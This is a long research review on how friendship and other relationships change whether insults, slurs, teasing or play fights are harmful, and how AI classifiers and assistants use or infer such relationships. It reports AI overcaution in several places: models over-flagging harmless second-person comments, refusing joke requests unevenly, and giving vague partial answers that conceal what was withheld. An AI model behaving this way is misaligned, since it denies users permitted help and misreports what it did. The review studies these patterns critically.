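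This supports the idea that friendship changes how a slur comes across, at least to White onlookers. It is much weaker evidence on whether the straight friend in the earlier example may use a slur to his gay friend. A slur rated "less offensive" can still be offensive, and these observers did not belong to the group the word targets. On the prohibition view, the group's own objections decide the matter, so White observers' tolerance would count for little. The link with attitudes to prejudice is another reason for caution, because an offensiveness rating partly reflects the attitudes of the person giving it.

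*Perceptions of Racial Slurs Used by Black Individuals Toward White Individuals* asked White and Black raters about a Black speaker who addressed a White person. The study compared the two forms of the N-word with "buddy", "asshole" and "cracker", a slur for White people. Both groups saw the use of the reclaimed slur quite positively. This fits Jeshion's claim that insular reclamation expresses camaraderie, and suggests that listeners can understand the friendly meaning even when the speaker addresses someone from the out-group.

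It doesn't follow that the White listener could use the word in reply. A Black speaker has the standing that most theories of reclamation require, and the word doesn't disparage the White person who hears it. Neither set of experiments tested how Black people judge a White friend who says the word to a Black friend, the case on which the theories differ most.

Written scenarios let researchers change one detail, such as whether two people are friends, and keep everything else the same. But raters then know if the two are friends, which real onlookers often have to work out. Raters also have nothing at stake, so someone who calmly accepts a slur in a story about two other people might react differently if a friend said it to them.

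### Telling play fighting from real fighting

Play fighting gives onlookers more to go on than a written insult. Smith and StGeorge (2022), in *Play fighting (rough-and-tumble play) in children*, a review of the research, list the signs on which researchers broadly agree:

- the children smile or laugh
- they hold back their strength
- they swap roles, so that the one who was on top ends up underneath
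- the bout starts with an invitation
- they stay together when it ends.

Smith gave teachers further tips in *When is a fight not a fight?*, a report in the British education magazine Tes. A real fight quickly draws a crowd, while other children usually ignore a play fight. Teachers can also check whether the blows are landing. Several of these signs appear only over time, so a photograph can show a smile but not the children swapping roles or walking off together.

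Young children rely on different signs. Veiga, Rebocho and Pomar (2025) interviewed 56 children aged four to six at a Portuguese preschool for *Play fighting at the playground*. The children described real fights in terms of harder blows, people getting hurt, and hits to forbidden places such as the stomach or mouth. Twelve could not say how a real fight differs from a play fight. Only one child mentioned facial expressions as a sign of play, and only one said that real fights tend to happen between children who aren't best friends. The children answered in groups of four, so some may have copied others or kept quiet. A child may also recognise a real fight without being able to explain how.

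Video clips test more directly whether people can tell playful fights from aggressive ones. In *A Comparison of Adults' and Children's Abilities*, Boulton (1993) showed 44 adults a tape of both kinds of fight between middle school pupils, which 8- and 11-year-olds had already judged. All 20 men and 22 of the 24 women agreed with the standard view of the clips significantly more often than chance. The adults made fewer errors than the 8-year-olds and about as many as the 11-year-olds.

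Men more often mistook aggressive fights for play, while women more often mistook play for aggression. Two playground supervisors could therefore be equally accurate overall and still treat the same children differently.

In the 1993 results, children were no better than adults in general at telling play fighting from real fighting. Exchange Press, a publisher for early-childhood educators, says children are better at this than their teachers and credits the finding to Boulton (1996), but the adults in that study, *Lunchtime Supervisors' Attitudes Towards Playful Fighting*, were lunchtime supervisors. Experience may matter more than age. Smith and StGeorge cite research in which preschool teachers with more education and experience were better at telling boys' rough play from aggression.

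Children who took part in a fight know things about it that onlookers can't see. Smith, Smees and Pellegrini (2004), in *Play fighting and real fighting*, showed children aged five to eight recordings of their own fights and of other children's. Participants judged fights by more criteria, and more informative ones, such as the rules of the game they had been playing. They were also more likely than non-participants to describe play fighting as friendly and free of hurt or showing off. Some of this extra insight had faded a week later. The comparison shows that participants have richer evidence, but not that their verdicts are more accurate, and a child who started a real fight has a good reason to call it a game.

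Schäfer and Smith (1996), in *Teachers' perceptions of play fighting and real fighting in primary school*, showed 30 teachers and 20 young children 20 filmed fights, and the two groups tended to agree about which were real. But the teachers said that in daily life they had trouble telling the difference about a third of the time, sometimes because children gave them false information and sometimes because they had missed part of a complicated sequence. A clip removes both difficulties, because it shows the fight from the start and no child misinforms the viewer. People's success with clips is therefore probably close to the best they can do on a playground.

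Some school staff respond to the uncertainty by stopping everything that looks rough. *Children are precious cargo; we don't let them take any risks!*, a systematic review of adults' views on active play in schools, found that staff often stepped in as a precaution. Teachers and midday supervisors at one set of English schools summed up their approach as "if in doubt, ban it!" This prevents some injuries but also stops many harmless play fights. Whether the approach is sensible depends heavily on how often play fights turn into real ones.

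### How often play fights turn real

A widely repeated comparison is between teachers' estimate of about 30 percent and an observed rate of 1 percent. Tes' *Boys will be boys* reports these figures, describes observations of 44 boys aged six to eight in Sheffield, and cites a paper for a conference of the Association for the Study of Play in Baltimore as the source.

The two percentages measure different things. The researchers found that 1 percent of *play fights* turned into something more serious, while the teachers estimated that around 30 percent of *real fights* had grown out of play. Both figures could be right if there were 30 play fights for every real one. Out of 3,000 play fights, 30 would turn serious, and those would make up 30 percent of the 100 real fights.

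The teachers whom Schäfer and Smith questioned gave an estimate that can be compared with the 1 percent observed in Sheffield. They thought nearly a third of play fights would turn real, which is around 30 times that rate. So teachers probably do overestimate the danger, but the evidence for this comes from the 1996 study, not from the figures in Tes.

The 1996 teachers also thought play fights were about twice as common as real ones. Together, their two estimates imply that roughly two-thirds of real fights start as play, far more than the 30 percent in Tes. Either the two groups of teachers had different views, or somebody reported one of the percentages as a share of the wrong total.

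Smith attributes the overestimate to teachers thinking of the troublemakers, who get into a disproportionate share of the fights that go wrong. Teachers may also remember play fights that end in tears better than those that end in laughter, because they have to deal with the tears, sometimes for the rest of the lunch break.

Other published rates are mostly low but hard to compare. Exchange Press gives less than 1 percent for preschoolers, citing Scott and Panksepp's *Rough-and-tumble play in human children* (2003). Veiga and colleagues give about 0.3 percent, citing the same article and two older ones by Pellegrini. *What is the Relationship between Risky Outdoor Play and Health in Children?*, a systematic review, reports 2.26 percent for rough play in one of Pellegrini's studies. That figure counts only aggression within a three-minute observation period, so it would miss a quarrel that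 took longer to develop.

Another figure in the review looks wrong. For "rejected" children, meaning those whom many classmates say they dislike, it puts the chance that rough play leads to aggression at 0.28 percent. That is far below the Sheffield average, yet the review also says that these children's play was significantly more likely to turn aggressive than popular children's. The original may well have reported a probability of 0.28, which is 28 percent. If so, rejected children's play turns aggressive roughly as often as teachers believe all play does. The 0.3 percent that Veiga and colleagues quote could come from the same mistake.

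Whatever the average, the chance that play fighting escalates varies a lot between children. Smith and StGeorge conclude that escalation is generally rare before adolescence but much more likely among rejected children. A teacher who knows the children might therefore reasonably watch one pair more closely than another, but may then blame a disliked child for fights that really were play.

### Harm between friends and partners

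Play fighting happens mostly between friends, so friendship is useful evidence that a fight is play, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody is being hurt. One student in the friends-and-family study wrote that he always teased his girlfriend about being fat, even though she wasn't, and that he knew she was sensitive about it. Only someone close to her would have known how much the remark would hurt.

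The laboratory study also shows how readily people use "just kidding" as an excuse. Kruger and colleagues asked writers and their targets to rate, from 0 to 10, how far the possibility that the writer was kidding made the negative comments acceptable. Writers who had set out to bring someone down a peg gave an average of 5.85, while their targets gave 3.10. The difference was much smaller when the writer had meant well. The hostile writers had an unusual excuse, since the experimenter had told them to be unkind, but they still knew what they had been trying to do.

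Kruger and colleagues cite similar findings for more serious wrongs. In studies of lying, infidelity and sexual harassment, victims saw the act as more serious than perpetrators did and thought the motives were worse. An onlooker who relies on the perpetrator's account will therefore tend to underestimate the harm. The victim's account is better evidence of how much the act hurt, though not necessarily of what the perpetrator intended.

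A boy can also use play fighting to show that he is stronger while keeping up the appearance of a game, particularly in his teens. Smith and StGeorge describe how the line between play fighting and real fighting blurs in adolescence, as boys show less restraint and swap roles less often. *The Rough Play of Adolescent Boys of Differing Sociometric Status* (1994) observed boys at break time and found that average and rejected boys tended to choose less dominant partners for rough play. That choice doesn't prove bullying, since an older brother who wrestles a younger one also picks a weaker opponent. But it makes it more important to see whether the stronger boy holds back and lets the other have a turn on top.

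The obvious check is to ask the target, but the answer may depend on how the onlooker asks. Targets are under pressure to take a joke well, and they may also have to go home with the person who made it. Kruger and colleagues separated the roommates before they rated the tease and promised that neither would see the other's answers. A boy has no such protection when his teacher asks him, in front of his friend, whether they were only playing.

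## Classifiers and assistants that are told the relationship

People who judge teasing or play fighting usually know something about the pair involved, but software usually doesn't. Researchers have therefore tried giving a model a message with a label such as "sibling" or "boss" and asking whether the message is acceptable. The label helps a good deal with bosses and doctors but much less with friends and siblings, who do most of the teasing.

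### A dataset of 49 relationships

The founding study, by Jurgens and colleagues, listed 49 relationships, from best friend and cousin to landlord, rival and fan. Unequal relationships have a direction, so a boss speaking to an employee counts separately from an employee speaking to a boss. Annotators first decided whether someone in that relationship would plausibly say a given message under normal circumstances, which ruled out cases such as a doctor asking a patient to cook her a hamburger. If the message was plausible, they then judged it inappropriate if the listener would feel offended or uncomfortable.

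This definition concerns discomfort, not harm. An honest warning from a friend can be uncomfortable, and someone who has heard belittling remarks for years may no longer react to them. Annotators were also told to imagine an average listener, so a joke about the brother's stammer would get the same rating whether or not he minds.

Most everyday messages suit almost any relationship, so the researchers looked for ones that don't. Four annotators wrote 401 messages, inspired by controversial Reddit comments. The researchers then used a preliminary classifier to search Reddit for comments that seemed to suit some relationships and not others. The final dataset has 12,236 judgements of 5,299 messages, and 4,647 of the judgements are "inappropriate".

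Two annotators rated the same 71 messages. On appropriateness, their agreement was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. Many of their disagreements were about what a message meant. After they discussed these and revised their ratings, alpha rose to 0.92, which Jurgens and colleagues consider the more reliable figure. The increase suggests that people share norms once they agree on what the speaker meant. But two moderators who work separately don't have that discussion, so their agreement would probably be closer to 0.46. The study had only five annotators, all of them its authors.

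The researchers trained several language models on about three-quarters of the judgements and tested them on messages the models had not seen. Each prompt included the message and the relationship. The scores below measure how well the models detected messages judged inappropriate for the relationship.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
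| MiniLM (33 million parameters) | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Random labels | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Perspective API | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Perspective did worse than random labels because it caught only a tenth of the inappropriate messages. Few of those messages contained openly toxic language. For example, "you need to get out more" has no offensive words, but it is rude coming from a stranger.

The gap between 0.70 and 0.16 overstates what the relationship label contributes, because the trained models had learned from thousands of these annotators' judgements, while Perspective had learned from none. A fairer test would measure how far the same trained model's score falls without the relationship label.

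### Why friends and siblings were hardest

The best model's F1 was 0.93 for doctors, 0.89 for bosses and 0.79 for complete strangers, but only 0.30 for siblings, 0.18 for best friends and 0.13 for friends.

The model did poorly on messages between friends partly because friends rarely say anything inappropriate to each other. It did better on relationships where more of its training examples were inappropriate (a correlation of 0.69), and for bosses that share was 72 percent. Rarity alone lowers precision, but it doesn't lower recall in the same way, and the model also missed 86 percent of the inappropriate messages between friends. It had probably learned from its training data that friends can say nearly anything. Jurgens and colleagues suspect it needed more examples to learn when sibling teasing becomes hurtful, although friends and siblings already had some of the largest training sets.

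More examples may not be enough. "Doctor" implies a fairly narrow range of suitable topics, so a model can often spot a bad message because it is off topic. This is harder with "friend", which implies very little about topics, and what hurts a friend often depends on that friend. Another of the study's experiments fits this explanation. When the researchers removed a whole category of relationships from the training data, the model did well on unseen workplace and professional roles but badly on unseen family and social ties. They concluded that the model had mostly learned norms about topics.

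The individual scores are unreliable because the test set had only about 41 judgements per relationship on average. For example, the model could have scored 0.13 on friends by catching one of seven inappropriate messages and wrongly flagging seven acceptable ones. The difference between 0.13 and 0.18 is therefore not meaningful. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the model also scored below 0.30 on old friends, childhood friends, cousins and step-siblings.

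Models do much better where someone has written the norms down. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi took rules on honesty, autonomy and confidentiality from 24 professional and regulatory documents and turned them into scenarios in medicine, law, finance and national security. Twelve models, most of them far newer than Flan-T5, recommended the appropriate action 95.9 percent of the time, but gave the correct professional reason only 25.6 to 76.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. The two studies differ too much to compare their scores directly. One difference is that the norms for what best friends may call each other aren't set out in professional rules.

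### How much conversation depends on the relationship

Jurgens and colleagues also estimated how often the relationship matters in ordinary talk. They took 64,844 lines of film dialogue that other researchers had labelled with the characters' relationship. They removed very short and very long lines, as well as lines that named people, places or companies, which might make sense only in one film. That left 47,801 lines and 18 kinds of relationship. Their best model judged whether each line was appropriate in its original relationship and in other relationships. Leaving enemies aside, about 19 percent of the lines that were appropriate in the film would have been inappropriate in a different relationship.

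No person checked those verdicts, so the estimate includes the model's errors. The model tended to call acceptable messages inappropriate, which would raise the figure. The figure also depends on whether a line counts fully when it is inappropriate in any one of the other relationships or only in proportion to how many, and the study's wording allows both readings. Scriptwriters also write dialogue to reveal who the characters are to each other, so films may contain more relationship-dependent lines than a family's group chat. The figure is best taken as a sign that such messages are common. It does not measure how many are insults, because a compliment on someone's looks can also be fine from a partner and wrong from a boss.

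### What newer models do with the label

Newer language models can judge a message in a stated relationship without special training, but they still do worst on friendship. *Hotter and Colder* (Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025) had GPT-4o mini rate about 800,000 Icelandic blog comments on 25 questions, including whether each comment would be acceptable to say to a stranger, an acquaintance or a close friend. Volunteers then answered the same questions about some of the comments.

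| Listener | Agreement between people (alpha) | Agreement between model and people (kappa) | Comments with two or more annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 0.62 | 0.76 | 129 |
| Acquaintance | 0.77 | 0.71 | 44 |
| Close friend | 0.44 | 0.36 | 33 |

People also agreed with each other least about close friends, so the model isn't the only source of disagreement. That human figure comes from just 33 comments, though. The task was also easier than real moderation, because the volunteers mostly saw comments that the model had placed at one end of its scale or the other. Friðriksdóttir and colleagues suggest that safety training may lead a model to reject remarks that people would tolerate between friends. That is plausible, but the kappa of 0.36 doesn't show whether the model was too strict or too lenient.

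A model can also give too much weight to a relationship label. *Examining the Role of Relationship Alignment in Large Language Models* (Altenburger, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) draws on about 665,000 public comments that Meta, Facebook's owner, made available to researchers. An automatic classifier scored the tone of each comment. After adjusting for age, gender and topic, strangers' comments scored about 5 percent lower for insults than close friends' comments and about 14 percent lower for humour. Friends seem to be a little ruder to each other in public, but the difference between men and women was much larger, with men's comments scoring about 36 percent higher for insults than women's.

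The researchers then had Meta's model Llama 3.0 write comments on 10,000 of the posts, with and without a description of the relationship. They measured how much the link between tone and the writers' age, gender and friendship differed between Llama's comments and human ones. Averaged over eight tones, the difference was 0.42 when the prompt left out the relationship and 0.89 when it included only how close the two people were. Including their ages barely changed it. Altenburger and colleagues conclude that the model overreacts to friendship labels, perhaps because friends rarely state their closeness in real conversations and show it in subtler ways. For example, one human commenter asked whether to bring golf clubs to the poster's new house, while Llama offered congratulations and called the poster "buddy".

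That experiment tested how models write, and a model that is too friendly in its own comments might still judge other people's comments correctly. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on judging. The researchers asked 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21 to label messages that adults had found harmless. Given only the message, five language models agreed with the young people's labels 49.5 to 63.5 percent of the time. The researchers then added who had sent the message, the young person's age and gender, and some features of the text. Accuracy rose by between 0.9 points (GLM-4) and 11.8 points (Qwen2.5). Because they added everything at once, the relationship could account for much of the improvement or almost none of it.

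Li and colleagues also report that young people were less likely to find a message toxic when it came from a friend or partner than from a stranger, but rated hurtful messages as riskier when they came from people close to them. This fits the earlier evidence that friendship makes a remark more likely to be harmless but doesn't make a hurtful one milder. The finding about friends and partners needs confirmation because, according to the study, all the harmless messages in that comparison came from public datasets, and the researchers coded their sender as a stranger. Without harmless messages from friends, the comparison can't show how often young people accept what friends say. The risk ratings have a related problem, because they partly compare messages that participants had received from family and friends with dataset texts that nobody had sent them.

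Recent models can be too harsh even when they know the relationship. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people how observers would react when someone breaks a social norm, using 450 short scenarios from an existing dataset. The observers were close friends or relatives of the norm-breaker, looser contacts such as coworkers, or strangers. People expected close friends and relatives to confront the norm-breaker directly 35 percent of the time. They expected strangers to do so 8 percent of the time and to do nothing 60 percent of the time. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, predicted more punishment than people did, and their predictions matched people's less closely as the relationship became more distant. When asked what observers *should* do, the models shifted from gossip towards verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.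 The study specifies the observer's relationship to the norm-breaker, not the relationship between an insulter and a target, so it is more relevant to the advice an assistant might give than to whether it can recognise banter.

The word "you" can also lead language models to flag harmless comments as toxic. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with crowd workers on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12 percent of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" and 51 percent of those that contained four or more. A single crowd worker flagged 6 percent and 10 percent, respectively. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Six other models shared the bias to some degree. The comments came from news sites, so the study doesn't measure errors on messages between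 friends, but teasing is almost always in the second person and would clearly be affected.

Showing Haiku the comment that someone was replying to didn't help, and slightly increased its tendency to rate deeper replies as more toxic than people did. In private messages, by contrast, *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* found that a language model with access to the conversation outperformed ordinary toxicity classifiers trained mostly on public posts. The classifiers may have done worse because of the change of setting as much as the lack of context.

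### How stated identities change an assistant's answers

Users often tell an assistant who is involved when they make a request. The most detailed experiment on this is in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026). It tested five models that newer ones have since overtaken: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.

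The researchers wrote 80 requests of the form "write a joke from a [speaker] that mocks a [target]" and filled the blanks with 33 identities. Claude's refusal rate for a wealthy speaker mocking a poor target was 67.5 percentage points higher than for the reverse. The difference was 58.8 points for GPT-4o and only 3.8 for Grok. When they refused, Claude mostly declined outright, while DeepSeek usually suggested another joke.

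Kim and colleagues measured the speaker's influence by subtracting the refusal rate for requests that named only the target from the rate for requests that named both speaker and target. Naming a blind speaker lowered refusals by 15.6 points on average, and naming a janitor as the speaker lowered them by 15.4. When the target was bisexual, naming a straight speaker raised Claude's refusals by 20 points. These prompts specified who tells the joke, not who the user is. If assistants treat users' descriptions of themselves the same way, people have a reason to lie, because anyone can claim to be blind and the assistant can't check.

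In another part of the study, the models read a fixed joke and wrote the listener's reaction. GPT-4o then scored how well the listener took the joke, from 1 (rejection) to 5 (delight). The table shows the scores when the two people differed in only one respect: sex, race or wealth.

| Model | Privileged speaker, relationship unstated | Privileged speaker, friends | Marginalised speaker, relationship unstated | Marginalised speaker, friends |
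|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemini | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Grok | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 |

Stating that the two were friends made every model's listener more accepting, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. In these figures, friendship raised the scores by the same amount whoever was speaking, so the gap between privileged and marginalised speakers did not change, although Kim and colleagues say that friendship weakens the effect of privilege. The gap did narrow slightly in four of the five models when the people differed in ten respects at once. Friendship seems to have added a small amount to a score that the identities had already determined.

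Some of that gap is defensible, since jokes aimed down a hierarchy can do more damage than jokes aimed up it. Kim and colleagues accept this and don't argue that models should treat every pairing alike. The error is clearer in jokes that target neither person. The models classified a joke about Chinese people as malicious 73.1 percent of the time when a White speaker told it to a Black listener, and 44.3 percent of the time when the roles were reversed. They rarely answered "uncertain", although that was an option and they had no information about either person except a label.

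### "Write a brutal roast of my best friend"

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a brutal roast of his best friend. The friend may be about to turn 40 and looking forward to the roast, or he may really be a classmate the user torments or a former friend who has blocked him. The assistant hears only from the user, who may be lying or may overestimate how much his friend enjoys being teased. Research on teasing suggests that such overestimates are common.

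The published rules described earlier help only partly. OpenAI's example of a user who asks the model to roast them relies on permission from the person who will hear the insults. Here that person is absent, and the user can't give permission for him. Anthropic's constitution allows the model to consider unverified context and suggests imagining everyone who might send the same message. Most people who ask for a roast of their best friend presumably want just that, so refusing them all would be a poor policy. Neither principle determines how brutal the roast should be or which subjects it should avoid.

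The assistant could believe the claim and write the harshest roast it can, or it could ask a question first. It could also write something that would do little harm if the claim were false, such as jokes about the friend's parking and failed sourdough, but not about his weight, divorce or mental health unless the user says those subjects are acceptable between them.

The choice between the full roast and the careful one depends on the stakes. Suppose that of 1,000 people who send this request, 980 are honest and 20 want to harass someone. A full roast brings each honest user a benefit *B* and lets each harasser do harm *H*. Suppose the careful roast keeps 90 percent of the benefit and allows 20 percent of the harm.

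| Response | Total benefit | Total harm | Best choice when *H* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full roast | 980*B* | 20*H* | less than about 6*B* |
| Careful roast | 882*B* | 4*H* | between about 6*B* and 220*B* |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | more than about 220*B* |

The careful roast is the best choice over a wide range of cases because it still gives honest users most of what they want. It would lose much of its advantage if harassers could do nearly as much harm with jokes about parking as with harsher ones. Someone who posts 50 parking jokes a day under the victim's photographs might do that much harm, but most of it would come from the repetition.

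Asking "Is he really your friend?" adds almost nothing, because a harasser will also say yes. Nearly every teaser in the experiments by Kruger and colleagues claimed kind intentions. It is more useful to ask what the friend jokes about in himself and what is off limits. An honest user can answer easily and will get a funnier roast. Someone who is lying can make up an answer, but he has to name the cruel material himself, and a request to concentrate on the friend's eating disorder would suggest that he means harm.

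*ClarifyDelphi*, a 2023 system by Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues, learned to ask the clarifying question whose possible answers would lead to the most different verdicts on a moral situation. That standard seems to favor "Is he really your friend?", since yes and no point to opposite responses, but it doesn't account for how likely people are to answer truthfully. To be useful, an assistant's question needs an answer that would change the response and that a dishonest user would find hard to fake or have no reason to fake.

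Slurs need separate treatment. A user might explain that he and his friend are both gay and ask for a roast full of the slur they use for each other. Under most theories of reclamation, he may say it if this is true, but if it is false, the assistant has written homophobic abuse. The assistant can write the jokes without the slur, which the user can add in a few seconds if he is entitled to use it. An honest user loses little, though he may still be annoyed at being treated as a suspect.

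In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate replies to questionable requests. Each participant imagined having an assigned motive, such as collecting classic jokes for a coffee-table book or looking for jokes to offend people with. A general answer without specifics reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The motive made almost no difference to the ratings. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance without being given the motives, so this result doesn't show that assistants can ignore them. Participants liked full compliance best even when their assigned motive was malicious, so their ratings don't show which replies are safe.

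The "partial compliance" responses in that study were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything had been held back. A user given the same treatment would get a weak roast of his friend and conclude that the assistant isn't funny. The assistant would be more honest and useful if it said that the roast skips the friend's looks and health, and offered to add anything the two of them already joke about.

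### "Is this message from my brother abusive?"

Suppose a user pastes in a message from her brother, "You're pathetic, don't bother coming on Sunday", and asks whether it is abusive. As the target, she can report how the message felt, which onlookers usually don't know. But she can't be sure what her brother meant, and she may have left out what she wrote to him just before.

The consequences of a mistake also change. If the assistant calls abuse banter, she may put up with it for longer, and if it calls banter abuse, it may damage a close relationship over one message. The trained model in the study by Jurgens and colleagues scored only 0.30 on siblings. Current models are far more capable, but they can't tell from a single message whether her brother was joking.

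An assistant that takes her description at face value can err in either direction. If she writes "he's always been abusive", agreeing may mean endorsing one side of a quarrel. If she writes "we always joke like this", reassuring her ignores her question, which is weak evidence that something is wrong because people seldom ask whether banter they enjoyed was abusive. But she might only be curious, or checking a message for someone else.

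Asking her a few questions would distinguish the possibilities much better than rereading the message. Does she send him messages like this? Could she ask him to stop without worrying about what he would do? Has she already asked? Her answers would help show whether both of them accept such messages and whether one has power over the other, which the word "brother" doesn't reveal. She also has less reason to slant her answers than someone who wants permission to insult a friend, though people in frightening relationships sometimes play down what is happening.

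The assistant can give useful advice without waiting for the answers. It can tell her that the message is hurtful if she didn't take it as a joke, that she can ask him to stop, whatever he meant by it, and that threats, fear or control over her money would make the situation more serious. This advice is sound even if her account is incomplete. But if her account leaves out that he is violent, advice to confront him could put her in danger. This makes it particularly concerning that models recommend confrontation more readily than people do, as Rai and colleagues found.

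In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), young adults in the United States worried that a chatbot could act confidently on only one person's account of a conflict. One participant didn't want it to turn the absent person into a villain. Another described replacing people's names with "person A" and "person B" before asking for advice, which protects their privacy but can remove clues about how they are related.

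Sometimes one side's account is enough for a partial verdict. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes a sample reply to a user who had called a friend's opinion stupid and defended this as normal between friends, adding that the friend could insult him back. The reply has good grounds for siding with the friend, because the user himself reported that the friend had asked him not to insult his opinions, and people rarely invent facts that count against them. Even if both had accepted such insults before, the friend no longer did. But the reply also tells the user that he knows he was in the wrong and is blurring a distinction to defend himself, though his account doesn't establish his motives. It also dismisses occasional mutual insults as an agreement to be jerks to each other, though plenty of friends enjoy that kind of agreement.

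## Inferring the relationship from a conversation

A relationship label helps only if somebody supplies it, and a user who supplies one may be lying. A model can instead try to infer from the conversation whether two people know each other. Experiments from 2026 suggest that models can do this moderately well from recorded speech. They do much worse with short transcripts, and text is often all that a moderation model gets.

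### Twenty seconds of small talk

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 96 pairs from Seamless Interaction, a large collection of recorded two-person conversations. Half of the pairs already knew each other, for example as friends, relatives or coworkers, and half had just met. Each pair played an ice-breaker game in which they discussed a choice, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Since every pair had the same kind of question, the topic revealed little about whether they knew each other, and anyone guessing had to rely on how they talked. The researchers also balanced the set across three recording sites and across same-gender and mixed-gender pairs, so that neither could reveal the answer.

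The researchers cut one clip of about 20 seconds from each conversation and presented it as a transcript, as sound, or as video with sound. Separate panels of 94, 94 and 92 Americans judged the three versions. Each person saw about a third of the pairs, and the majority vote on each clip was the crowd's answer. Twenty-six models from seven companies judged the same clips in July 2026. That total counts a model more than once if it received different kinds of clip or ran with different reasoning settings.

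| Clip | Judge | Accuracy (%) | Acquainted pairs recognised (%) | Strangers recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Best model (GPT-4o mini) | 56.2 | 20.8 | 91.7 |
| Text | Human crowd | 51.0 | 59.6 | 42.6 |
| Audio | Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 66.7 | 39.6 | 93.8 |
| Audio | Human crowd | 63.5 | 64.6 | 62.5 |
| Video with sound | Best model (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 66.7 | 41.7 | 91.7 |
| Video with sound | Human crowd | 71.9 | 70.2 | 74.5 |

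Random guessing would be right half the time, and no text result beat that by a statistically significant margin. The best model and the crowd did not differ significantly on any kind of clip. This comparison slightly favors the models, because the best one was picked from nine with text, twelve with audio and five with video, based on scores on the same 96 clips. Only three of the 26 did significantly better than chance, and all three were Google's.

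Individual people were less accurate than the crowd, averaging 56.3 percent with audio alone and 60.9 percent when they could also see the pair. The best model scored the same with and without pictures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.3 percent when it got the video.

The text result may not hold for ordinary messages between friends, because Girard and colleagues chose the game for how little its content reveals. Friends normally mention people and plans that strangers wouldn't know about, so a longer or more natural transcript should be more informative, but a single reported insult contains even less information than 20 seconds of small talk.

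### Why the lean towards "stranger" matters

Suppose a moderation model excuses insults between people who seem to know each other. If it had the best audio model's error rates, it would mistake about 60 percent of acquainted pairs for strangers and wrongly flag their friendly banter. The audio model's overall accuracy of 66.7 percent doesn't reflect this problem because the model does so well on strangers.

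Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates two reasons a judge might get a particular score. *H* is the share of acquainted pairs that the judge calls familiar, and *F* is the share of pairs of strangers that the judge calls familiar. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, where 0.5 becomes 0.

- Discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), which is higher when the judge can tell the two groups apart.
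- The criterion is *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which is 0 when the judge favours neither answer and positive when the judge leans towards "stranger".

The best audio model and the human crowd with video were about equally good at telling acquainted pairs from strangers (*d′* of 1.21 and 1.16), but the model needed much more evidence before it answered "familiar" (*c* of 0.86, compared with 0.06 for the crowd). If the evidence follows the bell curves that the theory assumes, the model would correctly classify about 73 percent of each group with a neutral criterion.

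The bias can therefore be corrected in principle. The models also gave a confidence rating with each answer, and a platform could try using those ratings to set its own threshold. It would need a separate threshold for each model, because they aren't all biased in the same direction. Mistral's Voxtral, for example, called every pair familiar. Girard and colleagues considered whether the bias might be sensible, since two random people usually are strangers, but that fact doesn't easily explain why the models' biases differ so much.

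### An illustration: sparing friends

A hypothetical platform receives reports of 1,000 insults, 700 between people who know each other and 300 between strangers. It takes no action on an insult if the judge calls the pair familiar. The table applies two sets of error rates from FriendBench to this platform and to a second hypothetical one, where only 100 of the 1,000 insults are between people who know each other.

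| Judge | Acquainted, spared (of 700) | Strangers, wrongly spared (of 300) | Acquainted, spared (of 100) | Strangers, wrongly spared (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model with audio | 277 | 19 | 40 | 56 |
| Human crowd with video | 491 | 77 | 70 | 230 |

On the first platform, the model leaves 423 insults between acquainted people exposed to removal, and the crowd leaves 209. Sparing insults looks fairly safe with either judge, since 94 percent of those the model spares and 87 percent of those the crowd spares are between people who know each other. On the second platform, those shares fall to about 42 and 23 percent, just as precision falls when abuse is rare. A tendency to guess "stranger" therefore exposes many acceptable insults to removal where most are between friends, but it is useful where few are, because it spares fewer insults between strangers.

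Real results would probably be worse, because the error rates come from cheerful conversations with sound, while most reported insults come from exchanges that are not cheerful and have no sound. A bigger problem is that the rule treats acquaintance as proof of harmlessness. If one in five insults between acquainted people hurt the target, the model would spare about 55 hurtful ones on the first platform, nearly three times as many as the 19 insults between strangers that it wrongly spares. The true share could well be higher than one in five when the target made the report.

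### Longer conversations

*Who Are They to Each Other?* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from a Johns Hopkins University team, tested models on 607 whole conversations from the same collection, most of them far longer than 20 seconds. The two people knew each other in 441 of these, so a program that always answered "familiar" would be right 72.7 percent of the time. The best result was 71.2 percent with text alone, 74.0 percent with audio alone, and 75.0 percent with both.

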